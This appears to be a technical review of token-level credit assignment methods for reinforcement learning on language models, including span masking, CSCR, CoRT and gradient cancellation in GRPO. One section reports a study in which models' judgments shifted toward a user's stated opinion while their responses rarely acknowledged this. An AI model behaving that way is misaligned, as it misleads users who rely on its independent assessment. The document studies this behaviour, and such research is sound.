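The formula uses the answer the model wrote, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a solution is correct until the last line, where the model adds instead of subtracting. Masking an earlier, correct step may make the wrong answer less likely, in which case the step gets a high weight. Because the solution's advantage is negative, training then penalises that correct step up to four times as strongly as it would with equal weights.

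Khandoga and colleagues analysed 13,737 spans and found 481 "distractors", spans whose masking made the answer more likely. Since 76.1% of the distractors came from wrong solutions, they suggest that verbose reasoning is correlated with failure. However, 83% of all spans came from wrong solutions. By their figures, distractors made up 3.2% of spans in wrong solutions and 4.9% in correct ones, so distractors are correlated with correct solutions. In a wrong solution, a distractor may even be useful, because it makes the wrong answer less likely.

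### Results with reversed and random weights

Khandoga and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. One control reversed the weights, giving the highest weights to the spans with the smallest falls in probability. Another drew a random weight between 0.5 and 4 for each token. The table shows percentage accuracy on 1,319 test problems, with the standard deviation over three training runs.

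| Model | Masking weights | Equal weights | Random weights | Reversed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 84.3 ± 0.5 | 83.4 ± 0.6 | 82.5 ± 0.5 | 81.9 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.7 ± 0.2 | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 85.8 ± 0.8 | 85.3 ± 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.9 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.6 | 78.1 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 1.5 |

The masking weights scored highest with every model, but they beat equal weights by only about one point, or 10 to 14 problems. The difference was statistically significant for Qwen2.5 (p = 0.002) but not for the other two models (p = 0.11 and 0.13).

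The controls make these small gains more informative than many larger ones. The masking weights average about 2.4, judging by their published distribution, so the method also makes updates larger overall. Random weights averaging 2.25 brought no consistent gain, which suggests that larger updates alone don't explain the improvement. Reversed weights did 1.4 to 2.5 points worse than the masking weights, so it matters which spans get the high weights.

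Masking is an intervention, so each score is a causal effect of the mask on the model's prediction. The reversed-weight control tests whether the ranking of the spans is useful for training. A ranking can be useful without measuring each step's contribution to a correct answer, so the control doesn't establish Khandoga and colleagues' conclusion that the method captures "genuine causal structure".

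Spans containing sequences of equations were 11 times as common among the highest-scoring spans as among the low-scoring ones. A simple rule giving equations extra weight might work just as well, and reversing that rule would probably hurt too. Longer spans also scored higher (an absolute correlation of 0.56), partly because masking them removes more reasoning and partly because it inserts more padding. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that models never see padding in the middle of a sentence during pretraining. Weighting spans by length, or by whether they contain an equation, would be a stricter control than reversing the weights.

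The method didn't help with programming. On MBPP+, a set of short coding tasks, the best pass rate was 53.7% with masking weights and 54.2% with equal weights. The span detector detects arithmetic but not loops or conditions. Khandoga and colleagues also suspect that masking works best when a single short answer depends on a few steps. A chat response usually has no such answer, so using the method in RLHF would require a different outcome, such as the reward model's score.

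Masking made training take 32% to 74% longer. The weighted runs reached the final accuracy of the equal-weight runs after 100 to 225 of 500 steps, which could make up for the extra time. But accuracy was nearly flat for much of training. With Qwen3, the equal-weight runs averaged 82.5% over all of training and ended at 83.4%, so small fluctuations could change when a weighted run first reached that final accuracy.

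### Re-scoring a solution after praise or blame

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, leave the solution intact and change the prompt. They add a message that the solution is correct and brilliant, or one that it is wrong and terrible, and recompute the probability of each token. If $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the resulting changes in a token's log-probability, its sensitivity is

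$$s = \max(|z^+|, |z^-|)$$

He et al. tested how praise and blame change token probabilities in 400 solutions. About 8% to 10% of tokens shifted noticeably under both messages, and over 91% of those shifted in the same direction, though one might expect the two messages to have opposite effects. Large shifts were common for words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", while numbers and mathematical symbols hardly shifted. They conclude that the size of a shift measures sensitivity to the prompt rather than a token's contribution to the answer. This is less of a problem for the opposite-prompt weights used in DPO, which subtract one log-probability from the other and so remove any shift the two prompts share.

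Their method, counterfactual sensitivity credit reallocation (CSCR), gives sensitive tokens less weight:

$$w = 1 - 0.2\left(1 - e^{-10(s-0.05)}\right) \quad \text{if } s \geq 0.05$$

Other tokens keep a weight of 1. A "Therefore" with a sensitivity of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.83. The method then rescales the weights to average 1 within each solution, so the total credit and its sign stay the same.

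The threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a 5% change in probability, which is small enough that numerical noise may matter. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that feeding a text back into a model gives slightly different outputs from those the model produced while generating it, because the order of floating-point operations changes.

He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on five sets of competition problems. Averaged over the five, CSCR beat GRPO by 4.7 points with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 2.1 with the 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change. If about 16% of tokens are sensitive, as in the 400 solutions, the weights of the other tokens rise by less than 4%. GRPO improved the smaller model by only 1.3 points. The scores average over 32 attempts per problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't capture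 variation between training runs. The smaller model's solutions also grew longer during training with CSCR than with GRPO, which may have contributed to its gains.

The reversed version of CSCR, which gives sensitive tokens more weight, also improved on GRPO at the same mild strength, though by less than the original. So at least part of the gain may not depend on giving sensitive tokens less weight. At higher strengths, reducing their weights made training collapse, while raising them brought little improvement. Training also collapsed within about 30 steps when He and colleagues used the direction of large shifts to set the sign of the update, even though this reversed the sign for at most 5% of tokens.

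### Rubrics as rewards

*CoRT* (July 2026) applies a similar comparison to instruction following, where the reward comes from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as using exactly three bullet points and mentioning the price. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes two ways to turn the results into a reward. The first is the share of criteria met, so a response that meets four of five gets 0.8. The second gives 1 if the response meets all the criteria and 0 otherwise, so the same response gets 0.

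CoRT re-scores a response with the criteria in the prompt and again without them:

$$d_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, \text{criteria}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a bullet marker has a probability of 0.9 with the criteria and 0.3 without them, the contrast is 1.10, while a word that the criteria don't affect has a contrast of 0. CoRT converts the contrasts into bounded weights and uses them to distribute the GRPO advantage within the response. This requires one extra scoring pass but, unlike *Rubrics to Tokens*, no separate model to judge which tokens are relevant. CoRT outperformed GRPO with the same reward by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

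CoRT redirects credit towards tokens that are sensitive to the prompt, while CSCR reduces the credit they get. The two methods can be compatible because the prompts differ. A request for three bullet points changes the tokens that satisfy it, whereas general praise mostly changes connecting words. The distinction isn't strict, though. *CriPO* (2026), which also compares probabilities under rubric rewards, found that the selected tokens included formatting and connecting words as well as facts and numbers.

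Like scores from opposite prompts, the contrast measures an effect on a token's probability rather than the token's effect on the reward. The difference matters when a response meets some criteria and fails others. Suppose a response includes the three bullet points the rubric requires but omits the required price, and gets a negative advantage because other responses included both. The bullet markers depend heavily on the rubric, so they would receive a large share of the penalty even though they are correct. *CoCA* (2026) addresses this by calculating a separate positive or negative credit for each criterion before dividing it among the tokens.

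Rubric rewards are closer to preference-based rewards than a maths checker is, because they can cover qualities such as clarity or completeness that have no single right answer. When a language model grades the response, its biases can affect the score, as a reward model's can. *MetaRubric* (2026) therefore gives credit only when a response passes checks of coverage and support, and separately tests whether the relevant facts appear in it. The main difference from RLHF is that the criteria are written down, so a developer can see that "certainly" isn't among them. But a rubric only describes what its writer asked for, and readers may still prefer a response that scores lower. CoRT's gains are therefore evidence about following instructions, but they don't show whether its weights would help with human preferences.

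### High scores for spaces and punctuation

Masking and re-scoring both seem to support the idea that connecting text matters less than calculations. But Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, found that apparently empty tokens can carry information. They asked two models, one from Google's Gemma 4 family and one from DeepSeek, to judge whether a story's author was in the wrong. Some prompts added that the user thought the author was. This lowered the Gemma model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and the DeepSeek model's from 72.3% to 62.5%, although the responses rarely acknowledged the suggestion.

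To trace this influence, Im and colleagues held each response fixed and trained a small network to edit the model's internal activity so that its predictions under one prompt resembled those under the other. They then used Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, to assign each position a share of the edits' effect. High scores were common at spaces, line breaks, formatting marks and words from the question. In the Gemma model, 29.5% of four-space indentations scored in the top 5% of their sequence, about six times the rate expected by chance.

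Im and colleagues checked the scores by removing individual edits at five high-scoring and five random positions per sequence. The median correlation between score and effect was 0.58 in the Gemma model and 0.68 in the DeepSeek model. In a response about a complaint to flight attendants, the edit at a single indentation made the model more likely to criticise the attendants' "behavior" later in the text instead of their "service".

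They also replaced the original models' activity at these positions with activity from the other prompt. Doing this for the filler tokens and the question together reproduced 16% of the suggestion's effect in the Gemma model and 19% in the DeepSeek model. Both figures are well above the result for random positions, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

These interventions changed the activity at a space but left the space itself in the text. A high score therefore doesn't mean the model should write more spaces, and Im and colleagues didn't use the scores in training. The result makes masking scores harder to interpret, because masking removes a span's words together with whatever the model was computing at those positions. The high score of "Break down the problem step by step" could reflect useful computation there, or just the disruption from padding.

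### Updates that cancel

Even a well-chosen weight doesn't determine how a token's probability will change, because all the tokens in a batch update the same parameters. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured each token's probability before and after single GRPO steps. For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved against the sign of the advantage. About the same share of tokens became more likely in correct solutions as in wrong ones.

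For a small step, the change in the log-probability of token $j$ is approximately

$$\Delta \log p_j \approx \frac{\eta}{N}\Big(A_j \lVert g_j\rVert^2 + \sum_{k \neq j} A_k \langle g_j, g_k\rangle\Big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $N$ the number of tokens in the batch and $g_j$ the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability. The sum contains the influence of all the other tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that this influence is strongest between occurrences of the same token that the model predicted with low confidence. Removing such occurrences from an update lowered the token's resulting log-probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 50% when they removed random tokens.

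Suppose "So" appears once in a correct solution with an advantage of +1 and three times in wrong solutions with advantages of −1. Let the rewarded occurrence's own gradient term be 1 and its overlap with each of the others be 0.6. The total is 1 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.8, so "So" becomes less likely even in the correct solution. A weighting method multiplies each advantage by its token's weight. Doubling the weight of only the rewarded "So" changes the total to 2 − 1.8 = +0.2. If all four weights double, the total is −1.6, and the rewarded token's probability falls further than it would without weighting.

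Cheng and colleagues argue that this cancellation gives GRPO a hidden form of token-level credit, even though it assigns every token in a solution the same advantage. Phrases common to correct and wrong solutions receive opposing updates, while words more typical of correct solutions keep their reinforcement. To test this, they estimated token advantages by having the policy continue from just before and just after selected tokens. In both correct and wrong solutions, tokens that training had made more likely had higher estimated advantages on average than tokens it had made less likely.

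Uneven weights can disturb this process. With equal weights, the updates to a stock phrase from a correct solution and a wrong one may nearly cancel. But masking scores are rescaled within each solution, so the phrase could get a weight of 1.92 in the correct solution and 0.7 in the wrong one, leaving a net update in favour of the phrase.

Cheng and colleagues also improved training without token weights by keeping all solutions to a problem in the same update and balancing the numbers of correct and wrong ones. Average accuracy on six maths tests rose from 37.8% to 45.0% for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, from 31.9% to 36.1% for Qwen3 1.7B and from 49.1% to 50.8% for Qwen3 4B. The 7B model had collapsed under ordinary training, so part of its gain comes from avoiding that failure. Balanced batches may also help for reasons other than cancellation. Still, the gains are large enough that a weighting method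 should have to beat GRPO with balanced batches.

Measuring token probabilities before and after an update, as Cheng and colleagues did, can show whether weights have their intended effect. Khandoga and colleagues report that the highest-scoring 26.3% of tokens received 42.5% of what they call gradient mass. They calculated this from the weights alone, so it doesn't show whether those tokens became more likely in correct solutions.
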